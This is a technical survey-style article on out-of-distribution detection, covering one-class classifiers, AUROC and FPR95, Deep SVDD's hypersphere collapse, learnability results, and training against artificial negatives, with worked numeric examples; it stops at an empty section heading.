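# Out-of-distribution detection with one-class classifiers and adversarially generated hard negatives

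## Recognising unfamiliar inputs from unlabelled examples

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different source than the data a machine-learning system learned from. A monitor on a factory pump is a typical case. Its designers have months of vibration and temperature readings from the pump when it is working normally but almost none from a failing one, because pumps seldom fail and do not all fail in the same way. The monitor has to learn what normal readings look like from those readings alone and raise an alarm when a new one departs from them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier, which should reject a user's selfie rather than label it as a dish.

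The readings from the healthy pump are the in-distribution data, examples from the distribution that the system ought to handle. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other distribution, which is unknown during training. A one-class classifier learns only from in-distribution data and accepts or rejects each new input as a member of that one class. The data may include several kinds of reading, such as those from a pump idling, starting cold or running at full load, but here they have no class labels and the classifier treats them all as one class. For each input x, it computes an anomaly score, which should rise as x looks less like the in-distribution data, and it rejects x when the score exceeds a threshold.

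*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines anomalies using probability density. If p(x) is the density of the normal data, the anomalies are all the points where p(x) ≤ τ, with τ small enough that normal data rarely fall there. The definition assumes that the remaining high-density region is small. Examples alone do not determine the boundary of that region, and normal data can vary widely. In biomedical datasets, healthy people often differ from one another as much as a patient differs from them.

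Researchers use the terms anomaly, outlier, novelty and OOD input inconsistently. Ruff and colleagues explain that, with cats as the normal class, some researchers would call a dog an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm an outlier and a newly created breed a novelty. They drop the distinction because essentially the same methods detect all three. In their survey, Yang and colleagues distinguish the terms more by task. Anomaly detection treats the normal data as a whole, while novelty detection looks for new categories, often as material for further learning. OOD detection usually starts from several labelled classes, and the system must still classify in-distribution inputs correctly while rejecting the rest. By that usage a one-class classifier is an anomaly or novelty detector, though many papers about one-class classifiers refer to OOD inputs. Low density does not prove that an input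 came from a different distribution, since a LaPerm is improbable among cats but is still a cat.

### Error rates and their summaries

Any threshold trades one kind of error against another. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Suppose an engineer tests the pump monitor on 20 healthy readings and 5 faulty ones. Eighteen healthy readings score below 0.3, and the other two score 0.5 and 0.8. The faulty readings score 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.55, the monitor rejects one healthy reading and accepts one faulty one, so the false-alarm rate is 5% and the miss rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches every fault but raises the false-alarm rate to 10%.

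Researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, 20 healthy and 5 faulty readings form 100 pairs. The faulty reading at 0.4 scores higher than 18 healthy ones, those at 0.6 and 0.7 score higher than 19 each, and the top two score higher than all 20. The faulty reading therefore scores higher in 96 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

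The other common figure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, where "positive" confusingly means in-distribution. To compute it, one sets the tightest threshold that still accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs accepted. This is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the example it is 20%, so a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 can still miss one fault in five. Neither figure accounts for how rare faults are. If one reading in a thousand is faulty, a false-alarm rate of 5% means about fifty false alarms for every fault that occurs.

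### Three ways to run a test

Researchers test detectors on labelled datasets, because no test can cover every input a detector has never seen. They hide the labels during training and use them afterwards to score the results.

The first protocol treats one class as normal and the rest as anomalies. With MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the researcher trains the detector on a single digit, tests it on all ten, and repeats this for each digit. The normal data therefore cover one class and the anomalies cover nine. Leaving one class out reverses these proportions. The detector trains on nine digits without labels and must reject the tenth, which shares its format and drawing style with the normal data. Yang and colleagues describe a variant that treats six digits as normal and four as anomalies.

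The last protocol tests whether a detector can tell one dataset from another. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), Liang, Li and Srikant define the task formally as deciding whether each image in a mixture of two distributions, P and Q, came from P, given a network trained on data from P. But two datasets tend to differ in much besides their subject, such as resolution, cropping and background, and a detector can score well by picking up those differences alone. A good score against a foreign dataset is therefore weak evidence for a detector that will meet unfamiliar inputs from its own camera. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warned that tests which learn to separate inliers from outliers with only two datasets can give optimistic results. Yang, Yu and Desell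 (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, raise the same concern and propose randomly splitting the labels within one dataset into in-distribution and OOD, so that the two sets of images overlap heavily in everything but the label.

### Generative adversarial networks

A second network can generate counter-examples when none are available. The usual method is based on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN's generator G turns random noise z into an artificial example G(z), such as an image. Its discriminator D takes a real or artificial example and estimates the probability that it is real. *Adversarial Threats to Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition in Wireless Networks* (2024) gives the two networks' objectives in their common form. The discriminator maximises E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],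 where E is the average and x is a real example. This rewards high outputs on real examples and low outputs on artificial ones. The generator minimises −E[log D(G(z))], which rewards artificial examples that receive high outputs from the discriminator.

Suppose the discriminator gives 0.9 to real images and 0.2 to artificial ones. The generator's loss is −log 0.2, about 1.61. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the discriminator's output on the artificial images. When that output reaches 0.5, the generator's loss has fallen to 0.69 and the discriminator's objective has dropped from −0.33 to −0.80. The discriminator then trains against the improved imitations, and the two networks continue to alternate. Most users of GANs keep the generator and discard the discriminator, but the discriminator is the useful part for one-class detection because it has been trained to tell real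 data from increasingly close imitations. However, a GAN's generator is trained to reproduce the in-distribution data, and Yu, Qu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Open-Category Classification by Adversarial Sample Generation* that a detector above all needs generated examples from outside the classes it has seen.

### With and without class labels

Training without class labels is useful because labelling costs money, unlabelled collections can grow much larger than labelled ones, and some data, such as pump readings, may have no natural classes. Where labels exist, an easy alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on the known classes and treat an input as OOD when the classifier's confidence in its predicted label is low, or when the classifier's internal features for that input lie far from those for the training data.

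In the position paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained to tell known classes apart is the wrong tool for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Training on cats and dogs rewards a network for using whatever features separate cats from dogs. An airplane may show some of those features, and the network may then label it a cat with high confidence. Its output indicates which label fits better, not whether either fits. They trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because nothing in training had required the network to tell them apart. A standard distance measure on those features reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

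They argue that confidence is no better as a signal. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the usual confidence scores had an average FPR95 above 60%. Confidence scores can also wrongly flag familiar inputs, because a photograph that shows several objects makes the classifier unsure of the label even though the photograph is in-distribution.

A one-class classifier may not escape the difficulty. Li and colleagues also tried the obvious fix, an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Artificial negatives amount to such an extra class, so they help only to the extent that they resemble the inputs that turn up later.

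The best score for detecting OOD inputs depends on the OOD distribution as well as the in-distribution data, so even an exact model of the in-distribution density may not give the best detector. Li and colleagues take in-distribution data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1, and score inputs by their density under a normal curve with mean μ. The true curve, μ = 0, gives −2 and 2 the same score. Moving μ far to the left improves detection even though the curve fits the data less well, because inputs further to the right then score as more anomalous. A short calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.86 for the true curve, rising towards 0.92 as μ moves further left.

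Training without labels has its own drawback, which Yang, Yu and Desell call label blindness. If each input has two independent parts and the training task depends only on the first, a network that keeps only what the task requires will retain nothing about the second. No detector built on that network's features can then detect a change in the second part. In their example, a network trained on unlabelled face photographs responded only weakly to eyebrows and mouths, and so failed to flag unfamiliar facial expressions. Full independence and full compression are idealisations, but Yang and colleagues argue that near-independence is enough to make a detector unreliable. By the same reasoning, a one-class classifier trained with artificial negatives will learn about expressions only if some of the negatives differ from real faces in expression.

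Labels help more when the OOD inputs resemble the in-distribution data. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, trained the same network with and without labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and then fitted a linear classifier on its features to separate in-distribution from OOD images. With photographs of house numbers as the OOD images, labels made almost no difference (an AUROC of 0.9997 with them, 0.9996 without). With CIFAR-10, a related dataset of similar pictures, they raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890. When the linear classifier was trained on a different set of OOD images from the one in the test, labels raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC by 12.3 percentage points, but only to 0.677. Because the linear classifier saw OOD examples in training, these results compare features and do not measure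 the performance of one-class detectors. They do suggest that a detector without labels will be weakest on inputs that closely resemble the normal data.

### Conservative concepts and open-category classification

A similar problem arises in AI safety when a system learns a goal from examples and then produces new instances of it. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with 3, 5, 13 and 19 as positive examples and 4, 14 and 28 as negative ones. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power 999. Because "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits nothing new, the article recommends a simple rule that admits as few further cases as possible, such as "odd numbers between 3 and 19".

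Arbital's other example is a machine that sees five burritos and has to make a sixth that is safe to eat. Counter-examples are a poor way to teach this, since the machine may learn nothing about ricin from a burrito containing botulinum. A conservative concept would rely on the positive examples, none of which is poisonous. According to Arbital, the boundary would have to enclose burritos and not pictures of burritos, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one, and a powerful optimiser might still find a dangerous instance inside a narrow boundary.

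*Open-Category Classification*, an AI safety post, calls for classifiers that can say "I don't know" on inputs far from their training data, so that an agent knows when to ask for clarification. The term comes from machine learning, where Yu and colleagues define the task as assigning each input to one of K known classes or to "novel". When K = 1, this becomes one-class classification, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes the same point about the closely related open-set recognition. The post proposes adding two penalties to the classifier's ordinary loss, one for complexity and one for the share of input space that the known classes occupy. A commenter pointed out that the volume penalty must be added, not multiplied, because otherwise a classifier could bring its loss to zero by calling everything unknown. Measuring that volume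 by enumeration is infeasible for images. The post lists adversarial samples among the possible substitutes, citing what it calls weak evidence from Yu and colleagues that such samples can trace the boundary of a class.

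## Why examples of one class do not fix a boundary

An ordinary classifier finds a boundary because examples on both sides limit where the boundary can go. A one-class classifier has examples on only one side, which causes three problems. A classifier that accepts every input can be a trivial solution to the training loss. Among the classifiers that do reject some inputs, many very different ones fit the data equally well. The data also contain no information about the OOD distribution, which determines the miss rate. Solving one of these problems may not solve the other two.

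### A classifier that accepts everything

Let f(x), a number between 0 and 1, be the classifier's estimate of the probability that x is in-distribution. The standard training loss adds −log f(x) for every in-distribution example and −log(1 − f(x)) for every negative (a training example labelled "not in-distribution"). Without negatives, only the −log f(x) terms remain. Each reaches its minimum of zero when f(x) = 1, so a classifier that outputs 1 for every input minimises the loss. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every input gets the same score and AUROC counts a tie as half.

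Logistic regression trained only on positive examples can lower its loss by raising its output for every input. The model is f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), where w is a list of weights and b is a bias that does not depend on the input. The loss on a positive example is log(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), and its slope with respect to b is f(x) − 1. That slope is always negative, so every training step raises b, and nothing in the loss stops b from growing. With w at zero, the loss is 0.69 at b = 0, 0.0067 at b = 5 and 0.00005 at b = 10. A single negative example anywhere in the input space would add about 10 to the loss at b = 10.

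Stopping training early does not help much, because each step also moves w in the direction of the training examples. If the pump monitor's readings are all positive numbers and w starts at zero, every weight becomes positive, and a reading with twice the normal vibration and temperature gets a higher f(x) than a healthy one. A penalty on large weights, the usual remedy for overfitting, makes the problem worse because it pushes w towards zero, where f(x) does not depend on the input at all.

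*HRN* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the one-sided loss and adds a different penalty, meant to stop the model from relying on a few features. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, compared this penalty to one on both the network's activations and its gradients. The reviewer objected that the penalty restricts the activation function, the nonlinear step after each layer's weighted sum, to functions like the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise.

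### Deep SVDD and its collapse

Other methods replace the probability with a distance. Support vector data description (SVDD) represents each input by a fixed set of features and finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the data. The points stay where they are, so the sphere has to be large enough to reach them. In *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018), Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced Deep SVDD, in which a neural network φ learns the features as well. Training pulls the network's output for every example towards a fixed centre c by minimising

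(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W‖².

The first sum is over the n training examples. The second is over the network's weight matrices W, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalises large weights. The anomaly score of a new input x is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². The hope is that the network must learn what varied training examples have in common to bring them close to c, so that an anomaly, which lacks those common features, lands further away.

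But a network that outputs c for every input also reduces the distance term to zero, and it cannot tell outliers from normal inputs. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. It is a case of collapse to a constant, where the trained classifier gives every input the same score.

A network with one weight shows the problem. Let φ(x) = wx + b, let the healthy vibration readings be 2 and 4, and let c = 1. Setting w = 0 and b = 1 gives a loss of zero, but a reading of 10 then scores zero too. Without b, and ignoring the small weight penalty, the best weight is w = 0.3. The healthy readings then map to 0.6 and 1.2 and score 0.16 and 0.04, while the reading of 10 maps to 3 and scores 4, so the detector works. If c were 0, it would collapse again, because w = 0 would give a loss of zero.

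Ruff and colleagues prove these facts in general and impose three restrictions. They fix c in advance, away from the output of a network whose weights are all zero, and in practice use the mean of the network's initial outputs. They remove the bias terms from every layer. They also avoid bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, which levels off at 1. If some feature is positive for every input, a large weight on it can keep a sigmoid's output near 1, and the next layer can use that constant as a bias.

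These restrictions limit what the network can represent. Doubling the input of a bias-free ReLU network doubles its output. This stops the network from mapping every input to the same non-zero c, but it also means that inputs differing only in scale can't be scored independently. In the example, no value of w gives both healthy readings a score of zero, and a reading of 3.33 counts as more normal than either. The proofs also identify some ways the network can collapse to a constant, but they don't show that a network that avoids these will stay far from a constant. In their experiments, Ruff and colleagues initialized Deep SVDD with the weights of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, so the method as tested needs a separate training stage.

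The Deep SVDD results suggest that avoiding collapse is only part of the problem. With one MNIST digit as the normal class, Deep SVDD's AUROC averaged 0.948 across the ten digits. Kernel density estimation, an older method that places a small bump on each training example, averaged 0.869. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD averaged 0.648 and kernel density estimation averaged 0.649. With birds as the normal class, Deep SVDD reached only 0.508.

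### Many boundaries fit the same data

Suppose all healthy vibration readings fall between 2 and 4. One detector accepts readings from 2 to 4, another from 0 to 6, and a third from 2 to 4 and from 9 to 10. All three accept every training example, and none accepts every possible reading. They differ only on readings absent from the training data.

More data from the class would not fix the boundary. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even when the distribution is known exactly, infinitely many regions contain 95% of it. A detector that accepts only the values in one of these regions has a false-alarm rate of 5%, whichever region it uses. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, one such region runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and another is everything below 1.645. A third is everything except the strip between −0.063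 and 0.063, so a detector using it would reject the values with the highest density.

The best region, like the best score, depends on the OOD inputs. If these come from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, the two-sided region misses 48% of them, the one-sided region misses 36%, and the region with the strip removed misses 99%. If the mean is −2 instead, the two-sided region still misses 48%, but the one-sided region misses almost all of them. Even removing the strip can help, because it would catch every reading from a broken sensor that always reports the average.

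### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD data without training on any. They consider a set of possible pairs, each with an in-distribution and an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable over that set if some algorithm, given only in-distribution examples, approaches the lowest error its class of classifiers allows as the number of examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair in the set.

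For a one-class classifier h, the error is (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h), where R_in is the false-alarm rate, R_out the miss rate and α the unknown share of OOD inputs in the test. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every α,

min error = (1 − α)·min R_in + α·min R_out.

The classifiers must be able to reach the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate at the same time. The algorithm learns nothing about α from its training data, so it has to choose one classifier for all values of α.

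Overlapping distributions break this condition. For example, suppose in-distribution data is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and OOD inputs from 1 to 3. Accepting everything gives a false-alarm rate of zero and rejecting everything gives a miss rate of zero, so the condition requires a combined error of zero. But no classifier can separate the inputs between 1 and 2, so the lowest possible error at α = 0.5 is 0.25. An algorithm that always rejects the overlap does as well as possible when OOD inputs are common, but at α = 0.1 its error is 0.45, compared with 0.05 for accepting the overlap. Detection is therefore not learnable over the set of all possible pairs of distributions, unless every classifier in the class accepts the same inputs.

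Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two distributions never produce the same input. The result covers classes of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability, and neural networks of a fixed size generally have one. The proof also assumes that for every input, some classifier in the class rejects it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept. Fang and colleagues also show that for fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this non-overlapping setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

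The number of possible digital images is finite, but this helps little. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with one class and finitely many inputs, detection is learnable only if the hypothesis space contains every possible classifier, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. A learner with that much freedom can accept only the inputs in its training data, and continue until the data include every in-distribution input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. The paper also proves matching impossibility results for AUROC, so using a measure that needs no threshold does not avoid the difficulty.

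The positive results depend on assumptions about the OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues give an exact condition for OOD detection to be learnable when the in-distribution data can follow only finitely many distributions. For each of these distributions, a single classifier must come arbitrarily close to the lowest false-alarm rate and to the lowest miss rate for every OOD distribution that might accompany that in-distribution data. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

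*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may vary from one distribution to another, and places no limits on the class of classifiers. Even then, a lack of overlap between the two distributions does not make detection learnable, because infinitely many pairs of distributions remain possible after any finite sample. Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance τ separates the distributions. The detector can then accept every point within τ of a training example, since no OOD input can lie there, and as examples accumulate these balls cover the in-distribution region. If that region has a bounded size, a fixed number of examples is enough, though the number of balls needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Detection is also learnable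 if the distributions do not overlap and their densities are sufficiently smooth.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such properties. But distance and smoothness depend on the coordinates used to describe the data.

### Low density depends on the coordinates

Rejecting inputs where the in-distribution density is low rules out the trivial solution and, for a given false-alarm rate, usually picks out one region. That region can depend on the choice of coordinates, because density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, and a change of coordinates changes the unit.

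Suppose a reading x takes only positive values and has density e^(−x). Readings above 3 make up about 5% of the data and have the lowest density, so a density detector with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects them. Suppose each reading is instead recorded as u = 1 − e^(−x). This loses no information, because x = −log(1 − u) recovers the original. The new density is the old one divided by the rate at which u changes with x, which is also e^(−x), so it equals 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The readings that were above 3 now lie between 0.95 and 1 and still make up about 5% of the data, but their density no longer distinguishes them from the rest.

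Another choice, v = (1 − e^(−2x))/2, reverses the ranking. Its derivative is e^(−2x), so the density becomes e^x, which is highest in the original low-density tail.

| Coordinate | Density near x = 0 | Density at x = 1 | Density at x = 3 | The 5% with lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 | x above 3 |
| u = 1 − e^(−x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | none stands out |
| v = (1 − e^(−2x))/2 | 1 | 2.7 | 20 | x below 0.05 |

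Garov and Chaudhuri's minimum distance changes in the same way. The gap between x = 9 and x = 10 has length 1 in x but less than 0.0001 in u.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in any number of dimensions, an invertible change of coordinates can change which points have low density. Under weak conditions, one invertible map can make a distribution uniform, and another can give each point almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, a map can even swap the densities of an accepted point and a rejected one without changing the overall distribution. Mapping the data to a standard normal distribution first therefore does not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data a detector's decision should not depend on the coordinates, because the decision is about the object and an invertible map keeps all the information about it.

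Their image example shows a milder version of the problem, with no unusual coordinates. They generated an image of nearly black pixels with a few white ones, which a viewer would pick out as anomalies. But the white pixels all fall within a tiny range of colour values, while the black ones are spread over a range a thousand times larger, so the two groups have the same density. A density detector therefore misses the white pixels and flags only one particular shade of dark grey.

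### Replies to the coordinate argument

One reply is that nobody chooses coordinates like v, because engineers record vibration in meaningful units, and an extreme reading in those units is a sensible cause for concern. This reply is reasonable where someone can explain why distances in the chosen units matter, which is easier for a pump than for the pixels of a photograph. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose features to mislead a detector, but point out that cameras, image processing and downsampling all transform data in ways nobody designed for anomaly detection.

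This choice comes up routinely with tables, because u is the quantile transformation, a common way to prepare a column of numbers. In *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared raw, standardised and quantile-transformed versions of the same tables. A row's nearest neighbours could change almost completely between versions, and the version that best separated the anomalies differed between datasets. They therefore compute distances in several versions and train a network to weight them.

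Others blame inaccurate density estimates. On this view, a better model might flag the photographs of house numbers that density models trained on CIFAR-10 often miss. Le Lan and Dinh discuss a paper that defends this view by assuming that in-distribution and OOD data never overlap. An OOD input then has an in-distribution density of exactly zero in all coordinates, so a perfect density model would catch it. This limits the coordinate argument to inputs that the in-distribution data could in principle produce. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that this limit matters much in practice, because even slight Gaussian noise in both datasets gives every image a density above zero.

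Another proposal is to accept inputs whose log-density is close to the average, since in high dimensions most data do not lie where the density peaks. This fails in u, where every input has a log-density of zero, which is also the average, so the test accepts every input.

Le Lan and Dinh favour dividing the in-distribution density by a second density that represents where anomalies come from. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. If the second density is uniform for x between 0 and 10, the ratio is 10e^(−x), whether computed in x, u or v, and readings between 3 and 10 remain the most suspicious. However, someone has to choose the second density. Rejecting low-density points makes this choice implicitly, because it assumes that anomalies are spread evenly in whatever coordinates the data happen to have.

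### Constraints that produce a boundary

Any method that avoids the trivial solution of accepting every input has to add something to the examples, most directly a penalty on the volume of the accepted region. As Ruff and colleagues note in their review, this usually means ordinary volume, so the result again depends on the coordinates. In x, the shortest region that holds 95% of the exponential data runs from 0 to 3, but in u every region that holds 95% has length 0.95, so the penalty can't choose between them. Deep SVDD can collapse because it measures volume among the network's own outputs, which the network can shrink without excluding any input.

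Restricting the network, as Deep SVDD does, can remove the constant solution, but the boundary then depends on an architecture that the designer may have chosen for other reasons. Limiting the classifier's slope, or how fast its output can change with its input, does not prevent collapse by itself, because a constant function has zero slope. The limit becomes useful when another term in the loss separates the scores.

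Artificial negatives restore the missing −log(1 − f(x)) term, so a classifier that accepts everything now has a large loss. Li, Liu and colleagues cite the collapse of Deep SVDD as a reason to generate artificial anomalies and train an ordinary two-class classifier against them. Negatives also replace the unknown OOD distribution with an explicit guess, and the ideal classifier then compares the density of the in-distribution data with that of the negatives. This comparison does not depend on the coordinates once the negatives are fixed, but the method of generating the negatives often does. For example, negatives spread evenly in x give a different boundary from negatives spread evenly in u.

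## Adding artificial negatives as a reference distribution

Engineers were training classifiers to separate real data from artificial negatives well before anyone had worked out what such classifiers learn. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) showed in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that when the negatives are drawn at random from a known distribution, the best possible classifier accepts inputs where the in-distribution data are dense enough relative to the negatives, and rejects the rest.

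### The level-set theorem

Let Q be the distribution of the in-distribution data, μ the known reference distribution that supplies the negatives, and h(x) the density of Q relative to μ. If h(x) = 3, equal-sized samples from Q and μ will contain about three times as many in-distribution examples as negatives near x. The level set for a threshold ρ is the region where h(x) > ρ. We do not know h, so we cannot compute this region directly.

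Steinwart and colleagues turn the search for it into ordinary two-class classification. In-distribution examples get the label +1 and a total weight of s = 1/(1 + ρ). Negatives get the label −1 and the remaining weight, 1 − s. Around any x, the weight of the in-distribution examples is then proportional to s·h(x) and the weight of the negatives to 1 − s, so the probability that an example at x has the label +1 is

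P(y = 1 | x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s).

The classifier with the lowest weighted error predicts +1 wherever this probability exceeds one half, or equivalently where s·h(x) > 1 − s. Dividing by s gives h(x) > (1 − s)/s = ρ, so this classifier accepts exactly the level set.

Suppose that a small interval contains 5 of 1,000 in-distribution examples and 10 of 1,000 negatives. At ρ = 1, all of them count equally, so rejecting the interval is better because it causes 5 errors, while accepting it causes 10. At ρ = 0.1, each negative counts a tenth as much as an in-distribution example, so accepting the interval is better because its 10 errors count as only 1. If the designer sets no weights, the ratio of negatives to in-distribution examples determines ρ, so training on 30 negatives per in-distribution example is equivalent to choosing ρ = 30.

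Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one, so Steinwart and colleagues also prove that the weighted error approaches its minimum if and only if the accepted region approaches the level set. The distance between the two regions is the share of μ on which they disagree. The proof assumes that h does not equal ρ over a whole region.

### An example with a normal distribution

Let the data follow a standard normal distribution, and let μ be uniform from −5 to 5. The negatives have a density of 0.1 in that interval, so h(x) is ten times the normal density, or about 3.99·e^(−x²/2). Setting h(x) equal to ρ and solving for x gives the boundary.

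| ρ | Weight on the data, s | Accepted region | False-alarm rate | Share of negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −1.66 to 1.66 | 9.6% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | −2.72 to 2.72 | 0.7% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −3.46 to 3.46 | 0.05% | 69% |

The best classifier rejects everything when ρ is above 3.99, because h never exceeds that value. Since μ is uniform, widening its interval has the same effect as lowering ρ. Drawing negatives from −10 to 10 doubles h, so ρ = 1 gives the boundary that ρ = 0.5 gave before.

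The weighted error changes little when the boundary moves slightly. At ρ = 1, moving both ends outwards by 0.1 adds two percentage points to the share of negatives accepted but less than a tenth of a point to the error. Near the boundary, P(y = 1 | x) is close to one half, so either label is about equally likely to be wrong.

The example also shows why the reference distribution has to cover all the inputs the detector will receive. A reading of 6 is far more extreme than a reading of 3, but μ never produces readings outside the interval. The normal distribution does, about once in 1.7 million readings, so every reading outside the interval has the label +1. The best classifier therefore rejects 3 and accepts 6. A classifier trained on a sample of ordinary size would have no examples near 6 and would have to extrapolate.

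### The choice of μ and ρ

The problem has a definite answer once μ and ρ are fixed, but someone has to choose them. Steinwart and colleagues state that μ and ρ together define what counts as anomalous.

If we draw the negatives in the example from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1 instead of a uniform distribution, then h(x) = e^(2 − 2x). At ρ = 1 the best classifier then accepts every reading below 1, including −10, so it cannot detect faults that lower the reading.

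The choice of ρ is more constrained, because it mostly sets the false-alarm rate. Steinwart and colleagues see little use for values far above 1, because the detector would then reject regions where the data are much more concentrated than the negatives.

The choice of μ can be wrong only if "anomalous" means something other than "outside the level set", as it does when the anomalies are a real class of events, such as network intrusions, whose labels are hidden from the learner. Steinwart and colleagues call this a hidden classification problem. A classifier can find the level set almost perfectly and still miss most intrusions because they lie inside the level set that μ and ρ define, and more data will not remove this error. The usual benchmark is a classification dataset with hidden labels, so it tests the choice of μ as well as the algorithm. Steinwart and colleagues consider the practice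 problematic for this reason.

They also warn that the theorem justifies only negatives drawn from μ with matching weights, and that negatives made in other ways may lead to poor results. One of these other ways is to use a generator that keeps changing its negatives to fool the classifier.

### Scoring a detector without anomalies

The theorem has a practical by-product. Before it, there was no known way to estimate from unlabelled test data how close an accepted region was to the level set. The weighted classification error can serve as a substitute, and it needs only fresh in-distribution examples and fresh negatives:

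error = (false-alarm rate + ρ × share of negatives accepted) / (1 + ρ).

An engineer can use this figure to tune a detector or to choose between detectors. Steinwart and colleagues used it to compare four methods. One was a support vector machine (a classifier that fits a wide margin between two classes) trained against uniform negatives. The others were a one-class support vector machine, which uses no negatives; a single fitted normal distribution; and a mixture of several normal distributions.

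In two artificial problems with ten features, the data were close to normal or to a mixture of two normals, so the fitted distributions did best. The machine with negatives came next for most values of ρ. The third problem used 16 months of outgoing traffic from one working computer, summarised as 12 features for each hour. On this problem, the machine with negatives and the mixture were nearly equal, and both had much lower errors than the other two methods at almost every ρ.

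The comparison disadvantages the one-class machine, as Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge, because the score depends on a reference distribution that the machine does not use. The traffic test also contained no labelled intrusions, so it could not show how many attacks each method would have caught. It measured only how well each method recovered a level set relative to uniform negatives.

### Uniform negatives in many dimensions

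A uniform distribution over a box is the obvious choice when nothing is known about the anomalies. With only a few features, enough draws will cover the box. But the share of draws that land near the data shrinks exponentially as features are added.

Suppose the in-distribution data fill a cube whose sides are half as long as those of the sampling box. In one dimension, half of the negatives fall inside the data region. In 20 dimensions, the share is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A cube 10% wider than the data region contains 0.55²⁰ of the negatives, or about 6.4 in a million. So out of a million negatives, about one falls inside the data region and five or six fall in the layer just outside it. The region has 40 faces, so most have no negative nearby.

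Nearly all the other negatives are easy to reject. If the data sit in the middle of the box, a typical negative lies outside the normal range on about ten of the 20 features, whereas a real fault may affect only one or two. Suppose a classifier accepts a cube with sides three quarters as long as the box's. This cube has more than 3,000 times the volume of the data region but contains only 0.3% of the negatives, so the classifier has almost no error left to correct.

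This does not contradict the theorem, which measures the distance between regions by their share of μ. By that measure, the oversized cube is within 0.3% of the correct region. More negatives would in principle reveal the difference, but each added feature of this kind doubles the number needed to put one point inside the data region. With 119 features, as in one of the datasets below, that number exceeds 10³⁵.

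### Convergence rates for neural networks

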